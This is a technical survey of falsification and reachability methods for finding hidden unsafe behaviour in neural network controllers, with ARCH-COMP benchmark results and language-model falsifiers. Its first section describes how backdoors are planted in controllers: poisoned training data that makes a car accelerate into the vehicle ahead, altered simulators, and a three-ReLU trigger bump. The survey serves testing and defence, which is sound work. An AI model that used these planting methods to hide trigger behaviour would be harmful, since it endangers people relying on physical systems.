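# Falsification and Reachability Search for Hidden Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Controllers

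## The control loop, the unsafe set and the hidden trigger region

A neural network controller is a trained network that turns measurements of a physical process into commands for it, such as the voltage of a pump or the acceleration of a car. Engineers train one either to imitate an existing controller or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward based on how well they work. Such controllers have done well in experiments with road vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance, robots and building climate control. They are hard to inspect because their behavior depends on thousands of numerical weights, so people mostly judge a controller by running it and looking at the results. A controller can pass every such test and still drive the process into danger from a small region of states that the tests missed. Such a region can result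 from a defect in training, or someone can create it deliberately.

Two families of methods look for these regions. Falsification simulates the process under its controller and steers the simulations towards a violation of a safety requirement. Reachability analysis computes sets that enclose every course the process can take.

### The sampled closed loop

The plant is the physical process being controlled. The plant and the controller, acting on each other over time, form the closed loop. The state x is the list of n numbers that describe the plant at one moment, and n is the state dimension.

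The controller works to a clock. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, a paper about a reachability tool of that name, give the standard description. At the start of each control period the network reads the current state and computes a command u. The actuator holds u constant until the next period begins, and in the meantime the plant follows a differential equation that describes its physics:

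dx/dt = f(x, u)

If the control period lasts δ seconds, the command during period i is u_i = κ(x(iδ)), where κ is the network plus any scaling of its inputs and clipping of its outputs. The network cannot respond to a change between two readings until the second reading. Under a mild smoothness condition on f, the equation has exactly one solution, so without noise the starting state determines the whole trajectory. There is usually no formula for that trajectory, so engineers have to compute it numerically.

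A water tank illustrates the remaining terms. In the version on the web page *Benchmarks*, which documents several test systems with neural controllers, water enters at a rate proportional to the pump voltage V and leaves through a hole in the base at a rate proportional to the square root of the water height h. This gives A·dh/dt = bV − a√h, where A is the tank's cross-sectional area and a and b are constants. The plant's state is the single number h, so n = 1. The network receives the error between the desired and actual levels and sets the voltage. Suppose the tank is 2 meters high and the water level starts between 0.9 and 1.1 meters. Then the initial set, the starting states that the analysis covers, is the interval [0.9, 1.1]. The unsafe set, the states that the plant must never enter, is h > 2. The time horizon T is the length of time the analysis covers, perhaps an hour, or 3,600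 control steps at one step per second.

Many requirements also involve timing. One of the test systems in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, is a steam condenser in a power plant. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, while the incoming steam flow may vary between 3.99 and 4.01. Both the input signal and the starting state can cause a violation here, so a search has to cover both.

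A safety result applies only to the initial set chosen for it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026), the competition's volume on neural network controllers, includes a quadrotor drone with n = 12 state variables, a control period of 0.1 seconds and a horizon of 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. Its three positions and three velocities may each start anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, but its three angles and three rotation rates start at exactly zero. A proof for that initial set therefore doesn't cover a drone that starts out tilted.

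### Backdoors and trigger regions

A backdoor is behavior planted in a network that stays dormant until a chosen condition occurs. The trigger region is the part of the controller's input space in which the backdoor acts. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, define a backdoored controller by comparing it with the clean one it imitates. Write M for the clean controller, M_adv for the backdoored one and y for the output that the attacker wants. Then

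- M_adv(x) ≈ y(x) for x inside the trigger region, and
- M_adv(x) ≈ M(x) for x everywhere else,

where ≈ means "within a small tolerance, except with small probability". *BehaviorGuard* (2026) uses the same pair of conditions for policies, the mappings from states to actions that reinforcement learning produces.

The controller in *Stop-and-Go* drives one autonomous car on a circular road and smooths out the traffic jams that human drivers cause. To plant the backdoor, the researchers collected observations and the clean controller's responses to them, added poisoned examples in which certain combinations of speeds and positions led to a harmful acceleration, and retrained the network on the mixture. One version of the attack brings the traffic jams back, and another makes the car accelerate into the vehicle in front, whose driver can then claim insurance. Total reward in normal driving fell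 by at most 1%.

The poisoned examples were all physically plausible, with speeds that traffic reaches and gaps that leave room for a vehicle. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the crash version with only three state variables: the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The trigger condition covers the states in which the planted acceleration would use up the gap within about a second. These states produce no unusual sensor readings. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) similarly uses a small region of ordinary robot poses as the trigger.

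Other backdoors respond to something that the plant would never produce. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research program on backdoors, notes that networks usually accept inputs that their environment does not generate, such as a gray square in the corner of a camera image. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call these simple triggers and use the term in-distribution trigger for a pattern that the unmodified environment can show. They trained an agent to reach a goal across a grid while avoiding lava, and the trigger was a group of lava squares in the shape of a cross or T. The agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it. They suspect that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect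 because most detectors look for anomalies.

A search over plant states can find a backdoor only if the simulation can produce its trigger. A simulated tank produces only water levels, so a search over them can find a backdoor that activates between 1.30 and 1.31 meters. Finding one triggered by a forged sensor message would require adding forged messages to the simulation.

An attacker may not need access to the training data. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors through the simulator alone, without seeing or changing any rewards. Their altered simulator occasionally shows the learning agent a marked state. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores that action, returns the unmarked state and continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones,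 which nearly always lowers its reward. The agent therefore learns to take the chosen action in marked states and to perform its proper task in all others. With marks on 1% of time steps, agents in three simulated robot tasks took the chosen action in 92% to 98% of marked states. The method requires marked states to lie outside the ordinary state space (in those three tasks, the mark was an extra flag appended to the state), so it is stronger evidence that a simulator can plant a backdoor than that ordinary plant states can be dangerous. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes a related attack that poisons a learned model of the environment, which the controller uses for planning, and leaves performance on clean inputs mostly intact.

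Average test performance misses hidden behavior that is rarely triggered. If a share p of test runs enters the trigger region, the average score changes by p times the damage per run, and an attacker can make p as small as the attack's purpose allows. Retraining the same controller from a different random start often changes the score by more. In one of the three robot tasks of Rathbun and colleagues, the backdoored agents earned 1,628 points on average and the clean ones 1,736, a gap close to the clean agents' standard deviation of 95. In another task, the backdoored agents scored higher than the clean ones.

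### The two questions and the three verdicts

Falsification searches for an unsafe trajectory, meaning one that starts in the initial set and, under an allowed input signal, enters the unsafe set before time T. Reachability analysis tries to prove that no such trajectory exists. A full answer to one problem would also answer the other, but the methods are very different because a single unsafe run proves the system unsafe, while a proof of safety must cover every trajectory. The initial set normally contains infinitely many states, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that no finite batch of simulations can establish that every one of them is safe.

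Reachability analysis avoids this by propagating whole sets of states through the loop instead of single states. The reachable set at time t contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time. Computing it exactly is undecidable for nonlinear plants in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all systems. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger than it. If the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe set at any time up to T, every trajectory is safe up to T.

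ARCH-COMP sorts the outcomes into three verdicts. *Verified* means that the over-approximation meets the requirement, so every trajectory does too. *Falsified* means that there is a counterexample, a concrete starting state and input signal that lead to a violation. *Unknown* covers the rest. Xie and Alanwar say this verdict carries no information, since it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones whose computed sets were too wide. A falsification search that ends without a counterexample also leaves open whether the system is safe.

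In the 2026 results, Sasaki and colleagues list 23 problem instances for CORA, one of the competing reachability tools. CORA verified 14 of them (one only after its developers had shrunk the initial set), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. One of the unknown instances was a spacecraft docking maneuver, in which the simulated runs looked stable but the computed sets grew over time until they were too large to be useful as evidence. For most problems, CORA first runs random simulations and attempts a proof only if none of them fails. If a run fails, CORA recomputes it with sets, because ordinary simulations have numerical errors.

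The two methods also need different access to the controller. Falsification needs only an executable model. The entrants described by Khandait and colleagues submit the input signals they found, and an organizer checks them to confirm the violation, without access to the controller's internals. Reachability analysis requires more information. For example, POLAR-Express takes as input the plant equation f, the network's weights and biases, any pre- and post-processing, the initial set and the number of control steps. A water company that buys its pump controller as a sealed unit can therefore run a falsification search against it if it has a simulator of the tank, but it needs the weights from the vendor for a reachability proof.

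### A running example

The smallest useful case has one state variable and can be worked by hand. Let the plant be dx/dt = u with a control period of one second. Holding u for a full period adds exactly u to the state, so from one reading to the next

x' = x + u.

The initial set is [−1, 1], and every state with |x| > 2 is unsafe. The first controller is u = −0.5x. Substituting it gives x' = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. For example, 0.8 becomes 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. No trajectory from the initial set leaves [−1, 1], so the controller is verified safe for any horizon.

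The second controller adds a triangular bump to u, centered at x = 0.8, with height 3 and half-width 0.01:

u = −0.5x + 3·max(0, 1 − |x − 0.8| / 0.01)

The two controllers give identical commands outside the interval from 0.79 to 0.81. At x = 0.8, the second controller gives u = −0.4 + 3 = 2.6, which sends the state to 3.4, inside the unsafe set. The state crosses the limit of 2 after about 0.46 seconds, before the next reading. So x = 0.8 is a counterexample, and the verdict is "falsified".

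A network needs very little room for such a bump. The commonest building block of neural networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three of them produce the bump exactly:

300·[ReLU(x − 0.79) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.80) + ReLU(x − 0.81)]

The bump acts on 1% of the initial set. For starting states spread evenly over [−1, 1], the average distance from zero after one step is 0.25 under the first controller and 0.265 under the second. A test that checks only the plant's final state is even worse at revealing the bump. When the state starts at 0.8 and jumps to 3.4, the second controller goes back to halving it, to 1.7 and then 0.85, and ten steps after the start it is within 0.007 of zero.

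## Falsification: turning a requirement into a number and minimizing it

A safety requirement has to cover the whole trajectory, because a dangerous excursion can be over by the end of a run. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. For each simulated trajectory, a falsification tool computes a number that measures how far the trajectory is from violating an STL requirement. The tool then searches for the starting state and input signal that minimize this number. If the number falls below zero, the tool has found a counterexample.

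### Signal temporal logic

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition on the signal at one moment. It has the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for some function h, so |x| ≤ 2 becomes 2 − |x(t)| ≥ 0. "Not", "and" and "or" combine predicates, and three operators place them in time:

- always[a,b] φ: the formula φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds ahead.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in that window.
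- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in that window, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

The operators can nest. One ARCH-COMP test system uses a neural network to hold a magnet in the air above an electromagnet. Its input is a target position Ref between 1 and 3, and its output is the actual position Pos. Khandait and colleagues give the requirement as

always[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > c → eventually[0,2] always[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < c )

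with the tolerance c = 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref|. In words, whenever the magnet is off target, it must get back within tolerance in 2 seconds and then stay there for 1 second. The arrow abbreviates "not the left side, or the right side".

### The robustness value

A true-or-false verdict can't guide a search toward a violation, because every safe trajectory gets the same verdict. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this problem with the requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within 2 time units. They plot two signals that satisfy it, one comfortably and one so narrowly that a little noise would make it fail. They define a signal's robustness degree as the largest disturbance it can tolerate at every moment without changing the verdict. Their paper uses metric temporal logic, which is closely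 related to STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, present measures of robustness in space and time, and a way to compute how these measures change with the system's parameters.

Computing the robustness degree directly would mean comparing a signal with every signal that violates the requirement. Tools instead compute an estimate ρ, the robustness value, from the parts of the formula:

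- ρ(h(x) ≥ 0, t) = h(x(t))
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(always[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b
- ρ(eventually[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same window
- ρ(φ until[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over t′ in that window, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over t″ from t to t′ )

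*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proves that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive.

In the running example, the clean controller u = −0.5x must satisfy "always |x| ≤ 2" over three seconds. On the trajectory from 0.8, the margin 2 − |x| is 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 at the four readings. The state moves in a straight line between readings, so the minimum margin is ρ = 1.2. From −1, the state goes to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, and ρ = 1.0. Both trajectories are safe, but the one from −1 comes closer to the limit. For "eventually |x| ≤ 0.25" over the same three seconds, ρ is the maximum of 0.25 − |x|, which is 0.15 from 0.8 and 0.125 from −1. The controller with the added bump sends the state from 0.8 to 3.4, so ρ = −1.4 for "always |x| ≤ 2".

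Fainekos and Pappas proved that the estimate never exceeds the true tolerance, so any signal that stays within 1.2 of the trajectory from 0.8 also respects the limit. But the estimate can be far too low. Every signal satisfies "|x| ≤ 1 or |x| ≥ 1", so the true tolerance is infinite, yet at x = 0.8 the formulas give max(0.2, −0.2) = 0.2. Fainekos and Pappas also showed when samples are enough to judge a continuous signal. If the signal can move by at most 0.05 between two samples, the sampled robustness value is larger than 0.05, and the samples are dense enough for the formula's time bounds, then no violation can occur between the samples.

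ρ is useful for a search because it changes gradually as the signal changes. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if the predicates change at a rate of at most L, two signals that never differ by more than ε have robustness values that differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. In the running example, that multiple is 1. But a search chooses starting states and inputs, not signals, so it gets a useful slope only where the closed loop turns similar starting states into similar signals, which a planted bump prevents.

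### Reducing an input signal to control points

An input signal has a value at each of infinitely many moments, so tools search only over its values at a few chosen moments, called control points, and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. The rule may hold each value constant until the next control point, draw straight lines between control points, or fit a smooth curve.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325. The throttle has seven control points over 50 seconds and the brake has three, so a candidate input is a list of ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, with no braking, takes the car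 to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so ρ is about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points takes it to 120.2, so ρ is about −0.2.

In the near miss, the car passes 120 shortly after second 20, so it is close to a violation in time as well as in speed. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes spatial robustness, the margin in the signal's value, from time robustness, the margin in its timing. Falsification tools mostly minimize spatial robustness.

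The dimension of the search is the number of control points plus the number of starting values that may vary. It can be much smaller than the state dimension n. The competition's model of an F-16 fighter has 16 continuous variables, but only three starting angles vary and there is no input signal, so the search has three dimensions. The time horizon T matters more than n, because the number of evenly spaced control points grows in proportion to T. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) describes a wind turbine test with a horizon of 630 seconds, for which the toolbox S-TaLiRo used 126 control points. Trying three values at each point would take about 10^60 simulations.

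Using fewer control points makes the search smaller but also excludes some signals, and a bad choice can exclude most of the violations. One requirement on the car is that it stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the results of Khandait and colleagues, uniform random sampling found a violation of this requirement in only 1 of 10 runs when participants chose their own input format. When only the input format was changed, to a prescribed piecewise-constant one, it found a violation in all 10 runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. A search that finds no violation has therefore covered, at best, the signals that its control points can express.

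### One run of the loop

Several of the other tools build on S-TaLiRo and Breach, two Matlab toolboxes that run the same basic loop. For the magnet, the prescribed input has three constant segments over 40 seconds, so the search has three dimensions.

1. Sample. The tool picks three target positions between 1 and 3, for instance 1, 3 and 1.
2. Simulate. It builds a signal that holds each target for a third of the horizon, runs plant and controller together for 40 seconds and records the magnet's position every 0.01 seconds.
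3. Score. A monitor applies the min and max formulas from the innermost operator outwards. The tolerance is 0.035 while the target is 1 and 0.095 while it is 3. The result is one number, ρ.
4. Propose. If ρ is positive, the optimizer stores the three targets with their score and uses the scores so far to choose the next three.
5. Stop. If ρ is negative, the tool returns the input as a counterexample. If the budget runs out first (1,500 simulations in the 2026 competition), it returns nothing.

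The tools differ mainly in step 4. In 2019, Breach searched in three phases. It first tried up to 64 corner inputs, in which every control point takes an extreme value (three control points give only eight such inputs). It then tried quasi-random points, which spread more evenly than random ones. After about 100 simulations, it sorted the results and started a Nelder-Mead search from the most promising inputs. In three dimensions, Nelder-Mead keeps four points and repeatedly moves the worst one to the other side of the rest. It needs no derivatives, so the simulator can remain a black box.

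### Searches that use only the scores

Simulated annealing makes random moves from its current input. It accepts every move that lowers ρ and some that raise it, with a probability that shrinks over time, so it can escape local minima early in the search. Evolutionary methods keep a population of inputs. The best-known one in this field, CMA-ES, draws a generation of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those with the lowest ρ.

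Both approaches depend on small changes in the input producing small, informative changes in ρ, so they stall on plateaus. Gear numbers are whole numbers, so requirements about gears give the same ρ over wide ranges of inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report ρ stuck at values such as 0.5.

The tool ATheNA deals with uninformative scores by letting an engineer add a second, handwritten score. It runs simulated annealing on a weighted average of ρ and the handwritten score. For the magnet, the handwritten score favors a low target at second 20 and has 80% of the weight. ATheNA's developers found such scores by reverse-engineering each model, so the method works best when someone already suspects which inputs cause failures.

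Bayesian optimization makes more use of each simulation, which suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses the model to predict ρ at untried inputs and estimate the uncertainty, and then simulates an input where the prediction is low or the uncertainty high. However, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) note in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that these methods scale poorly as the number of input parameters grows, which discourages using many control points.

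Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, has two variants of this idea. ConBO-LS starts with 100 samples and then tries to falsify all the requirements on a plant together, because a run that nearly violates one can be informative about another. Part-X divides the input space into boxes and fits a separate model in each, so it needs ρ to be continuous only locally. It also estimates the share of inputs that violate the requirement.

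### Building the input one segment at a time

All these methods choose a complete input before the simulation starts. But a violation at second 20 depends only on the input the plant received before then, so a search can build the input in time order. FalStar, a 2019 entrant, divides the horizon into 5-second segments and searches a tree whose branches are the possible input values for each segment. Monte Carlo tree search runs more simulations on the branches that have come closest to a violation. Another FalStar algorithm starts with very few control points and adds more only if those don't produce a violation. Long horizons remain hard because the number of branches multiplies with each segment. Requirements are also hard to falsify when the early part of a run doesn't help predict what will follow.

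CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to search for violations. A neural network receives the plant's output and generates the next piece of input. After each piece, a monitor computes how much the latest behavior has contributed to a violation, and this number serves as the reward. The network therefore gets feedback many times during a run instead of a single score at the end.

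Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed to test aircraft collision avoidance systems, also searches sequentially but assigns a probability to each disturbance. Its reward combines closeness to failure with likelihood, so the search favors the most probable path to a failure. This is sensible for sensor noise and gusts of wind, but less suitable for finding a trigger that an attacker has placed in a region the system rarely reaches in ordinary operation.

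### Surrogates and false alarms

When one simulation takes hours, even 50 take too long. ARIsTEO searches on a surrogate, a faster model that approximates the simulator. It runs the real simulator once and fits an equation that predicts the next output from a few recent inputs and outputs. It then runs S-TaLiRo's search on that equation and tests the candidate input it finds on the real simulator. If the input violates the requirement there too, the search ends. Otherwise, ARIsTEO refits the equation with the new data and searches again.

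FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree that predicts ρ directly from the input. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, such as "first target below 1.4 and third target above 2.7". FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if no prediction is negative, and simulates inputs from its box. If none violates the requirement, it collects more data and grows a new tree.

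FReaK uses a linear surrogate. It replaces the state with a longer list of quantities computed from it, chosen so that they evolve almost linearly. Because the surrogate is linear, FReaK can compute its reachable set and solve for the trajectory with the lowest ρ. Kötz and colleagues object that such a model is generally inexact for nonlinear plants and does badly on plants with several equilibria.

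These loops correct only the surrogate's false alarms, because a false alarm triggers a real simulation that exposes it. If the surrogate has smoothed over a narrow dangerous region, it raises no alarm, and nothing prompts the loop to simulate that region.

### Learning an automaton

FalCAuN turns the closed loop into a finite machine. It restricts inputs and outputs to a few levels at fixed time steps and runs simulations to learn a Mealy machine, a table that gives an output and a next state for each state and input. It then uses model checking to search the learned machine exhaustively for violations, and tries any it finds on the simulator. The learned machine can be reused for several requirements on the same plant, which spreads the computation spent on learning across them.

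The restriction to levels is also FalCAuN's main weakness. For the steam condenser, it allows three steam flows, 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01, with one choice per second. That gives 3^35 possible signals over 35 seconds, about 5 × 10^16, but none of them includes a flow of 4.005. A time bound of 0.05 seconds would require steps no longer than that, which are too short for FalCAuN to work with. It also ignores some of what happens between steps, which is why the organizers could not confirm some of the counterexamples it reported.

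### Gradients taken through the network

If the simulator can provide information on how the closed loop responds to small changes, a search can use it to compute which way to change the input. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) introduces a method that does this. Yaghoubi and Fainekos call it gray-box because it needs local linear approximations of the plant and controller together, which Matlab's Simulink can supply, but doesn't need the plant's equations or the network's architecture.

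The min and max formulas have kinks, so ρ has no derivative everywhere. Yaghoubi and Fainekos get around this by noting that its size is the distance between one point on the trajectory, reached at the critical time t*, and one point z* of the set that decides the verdict. They then minimize

J = ½·‖x(t*) − z*‖²

with t* and z* fixed. Along the current trajectory, the simulator supplies matrices A(t) and B(t) that describe how a small change in the state x or in the external input w affects dx/dt. An auxiliary vector λ then carries the error backwards through time:

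- At the critical time, λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*.
- From t* back to 0, dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀ·λ.
- The starting state moves in the direction −λ(0), and the input at each time t in the direction −B(t)ᵀ·λ(t).

The tool clips the results to the allowed ranges, simulates again and finds a new t* and z*. It lengthens its steps after an improvement and shortens them otherwise. Because B(t) gives a correction at every moment, the method can reshape the whole input signal and needs no control points.

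In the clean running example, a trajectory from 0.8 is closest to the unsafe set at the start, so t* = 0, z* = 2 and λ(0) = 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The search therefore moves the starting state up. After a few rounds the state reaches 1, the edge of the initial set, where ρ = 1. No starting state gives a lower ρ, so this is the global minimum. In general the search finds only a local minimum, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos restart it from points generated by random sampling or simulated annealing.

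The method can handle recurrent networks by treating their internal memory as extra state variables. It requires smooth activation functions, so it does not currently cover ReLU networks. Yaghoubi and Fainekos found violations in a case study where black-box methods failed. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review, criticizes the case studies for not comparing the method with an earlier gray-box method or with white-box ones. The 2019 competition provides stronger support, because S-TaLiRo combined with this gradient step was the only entrant to violate the steam condenser's requirement, although that benchmark came from Yaghoubi and Fainekos themselves.

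### Language models as falsifiers

Numerical optimizers start with no information about what their inputs mean. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, which replaces the optimizer with a large language model. Its prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. Each attempt is listed with its ρ, the outputs at the control points, and the critical time (the moment that determined ρ). The model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

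An experiment with a small model, GPT-5-nano, compared four versions of the prompt to measure how much the extra information helps. For the car's speed limit, a prompt with only numbered inputs and scores succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, after an average of 25.2 simulations. With the names and the formula added, it succeeded in all 10, after an average of 1.4. An open-weight model given the same task reasoned briefly that exceeding 120 requires high throttle and little braking.

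The main comparison ran LLM-Falsifier using GPT-5-mini with a limit of 100 simulations per run and took the other tools' results from the 2025 competition, where the limit was 1,500. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, and on six it succeeded with its first simulation in every run. However, each round on the car took 82 seconds on average, and the whole evaluation cost around $100.

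The results on neural network controllers were much weaker. On the magnet's settling requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in 1 run of 10, while uniform random sampling succeeded in all 10 after about 39 simulations. LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the version with a looser tolerance (0.04 in place of 0.03) or of the steam condenser's requirement. In every run, its first simulation violated a third requirement on the magnet, for which random sampling found no violations. But the prompt without names or formula did equally well, so an understanding of the requirement cannot explain this success. The model may have proposed a regular signal that random sampling almost never produces.

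Part of the weakness may come from the limit of 100 simulations. GLLMPro, another language-model falsifier, entered the 2026 competition with GPT-5 and the full 1,500 simulations. Using the prescribed input format, it violated both versions of the settling requirement in all ten runs, after an average of 158 and 170 simulations. Random sampling in that format needed 277 simulations for the standard version and violated the looser one in only 4 runs. Scores evidently still help a language model when names do not, but the quick successes come from physical common sense, such as knowing that full throttle makes a car go fast, and a planted trigger need not follow that kind of connection.

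### Optimal control on learned dynamics

Kötz and colleagues combine a surrogate with gradients in a tool called FalConN. It first simulates the real system once, using an input that jumps between its extreme values, and then repeats four steps.

1. It trains a neural ordinary differential equation, a small network that predicts the rate of change dx/dt from the state and the input.
2. It runs symbolic regression, a search over formulas, to find a compact expression that behaves like the network. The expression may use arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines.
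3. It solves an optimal control problem: of all inputs within the allowed range, find the one that makes ρ lowest for the learned formula. The formula has exact derivatives, which a standard solver can use.
4. It tries this input on the real system. If ρ is negative there, the search ends. If not, the new trajectory joins the training data.

Step 3 also needs a smooth version of ρ, so FalConN replaces the minimum of a₁, …, a_m with −(1/k)·log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m)), which approaches the true minimum as k grows. Kötz and colleagues set k = 2, a low value that keeps the problem smooth but makes the approximation less accurate. For the two values 1.2 and 1.0, it gives 0.74 instead of 1.0, and the error can grow with the number of time steps. The final verdict does not depend on this approximation, because Breach computes the exact ρ from the real trajectory.

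With a budget of ten simulations per run, FalConN found a violation of the magnet's settling requirement in all 10 runs, after an average of 3.0 simulations. It also violated the looser version in all 10 runs, after an average of 2.4 simulations. FReaK, the best of the other tools on that version in the 2024 competition, had needed an average of 30.9. On the third requirement, FalConN succeeded in 6 runs, after an average of 4.8 simulations. Kötz and colleagues did not count cases where the solver failed to converge but its output happened to violate the requirement.

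That comparison favors FalConN. The competition rules allow the magnet's target to jump at most once every 3 seconds, or give it exactly three constant segments. FalConN could choose a new target every 0.2 seconds, and its counterexamples for the settling requirement move the target so often that the magnet never settles. The other tools could not submit such signals. The experiments still show that a handful of simulations can be enough to model this plant and its neural controller accurately enough to find a counterexample. However, the magnet's position responds smoothly to its target, and a formula learned from three trajectories would miss a bump that none of them had reached.

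### Requirements that mix scales

One more requirement on the car reads: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, then the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Under the min and max formulas,

ρ = max( peak engine speed − 3000, 35 − peak car speed ).

A violation requires both terms to be negative, so the engine must turn slowly while the car goes fast. Suppose a run peaks at 4,000 rpm and a speed of 30. Then ρ = max(1000, 5) = 1000. Another run with the same engine speed that reaches 34 also scores 1000, although it is closer to a violation. Until the engine speed falls almost to 3,000 rpm, the car's speed has no effect on the score, so the optimizer is likely to reduce the throttle and end up with a slow car. This masking of a signal with small numbers by one with large numbers is the scale problem.

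Dividing each signal by its typical range helps, but someone has to choose the ranges, and the choice changes which inputs look promising. ForeSee avoids comparing the two terms. It measures one part of the formula as a number and checks the other parts only as true or false, so the search might lower the engine speed first and then work on the car's speed alone. Nobody knows in advance which part to select, so ForeSee runs a Monte Carlo tree search over the parts of the formula and uses CMA-ES to minimize the selected part. The tree search also uses simulations. In the 2026 results for this requirement, ForeSee needed an average of 108 simulations with the prescribed input format, compared with 157 for uniform random sampling and 34 for CRLFal.

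Language models can avoid the scale problem by reading the formula. In the trace that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues print, the model infers that speed must be high early while the revolutions stay low. LLM-Falsifier took 3.3 simulations on average. The scale problem does not affect the magnet or the steam condenser, since each of their requirements constrains a single physical quantity.

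## How often falsification tools succeed on neural network controllers

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP gives all entrants the same plants and requirements. Khandait and colleagues call a direct comparison challenging because the tools work so differently, but they offer the results as a starting point. Among the neural network controllers, most tools find a violation for the levitating magnet, but no 2026 entrant found one for the steam condenser.

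### The competition's rules

In 2026, each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement, because most of the algorithms make random choices. Each run could use up to 1,500 simulations. Khandait and colleagues list how many runs found a violation and how many simulations those runs took on average. The average excludes failed runs, so a tool that rarely finds a violation can still have a low average. Some entrants had different limits. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations, Part-X could use 2,000, and ConBO-LS used a total of 1,500 for all the requirements on a plant.

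Each requirement comes with up to two options for the input format. In the first, teams design their own format, provided they can justify it from the problem statement without using knowledge of a solution. In the second, the format is prescribed, for example three constant segments for the magnet's target position and 20 for the condenser's steam flow. Results in the prescribed format are better evidence about the search algorithms, because no team can benefit from choosing a better format.

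Since 2021, the organizers have also used a separate program to check whether each submitted signal stays within the allowed range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness value fits the verdict. In 2025, the program rejected the magnet results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA, but the organizers inspected the signals by hand and found them correct. The program did not confirm the two tools' magnet results in 2026 either, and the organizers plan to investigate the discrepancies.

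### The levitating magnet

The competition's two main requirements for the magnet are NN, the settling requirement described earlier, and NNx. NNx restricts the target to between 1.95 and 2.05 and requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 during the first second. The magnet must then stay between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second, starting no later than second 1.5, and between 1.825 and 2.175 from second 2 to second 3.

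The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded, with the average number of simulations in parentheses. The last column, included for comparison, covers the car with automatic transmission, which has a conventional controller. It shows how many of the car's ten requirements the tool falsified in all ten runs. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so its figures come from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*.

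| Tool | NN, own format | NN, prescribed format | NNx, prescribed format | Transmission, prescribed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (39) | 10 (277) | 8 (457) | 9 of 10 |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 10 (129) | 10 (142) | 6 of 10 |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 10 (53) | 10 (228) | 8 of 10 |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 10 (127) | 0 | 8 of 10 |
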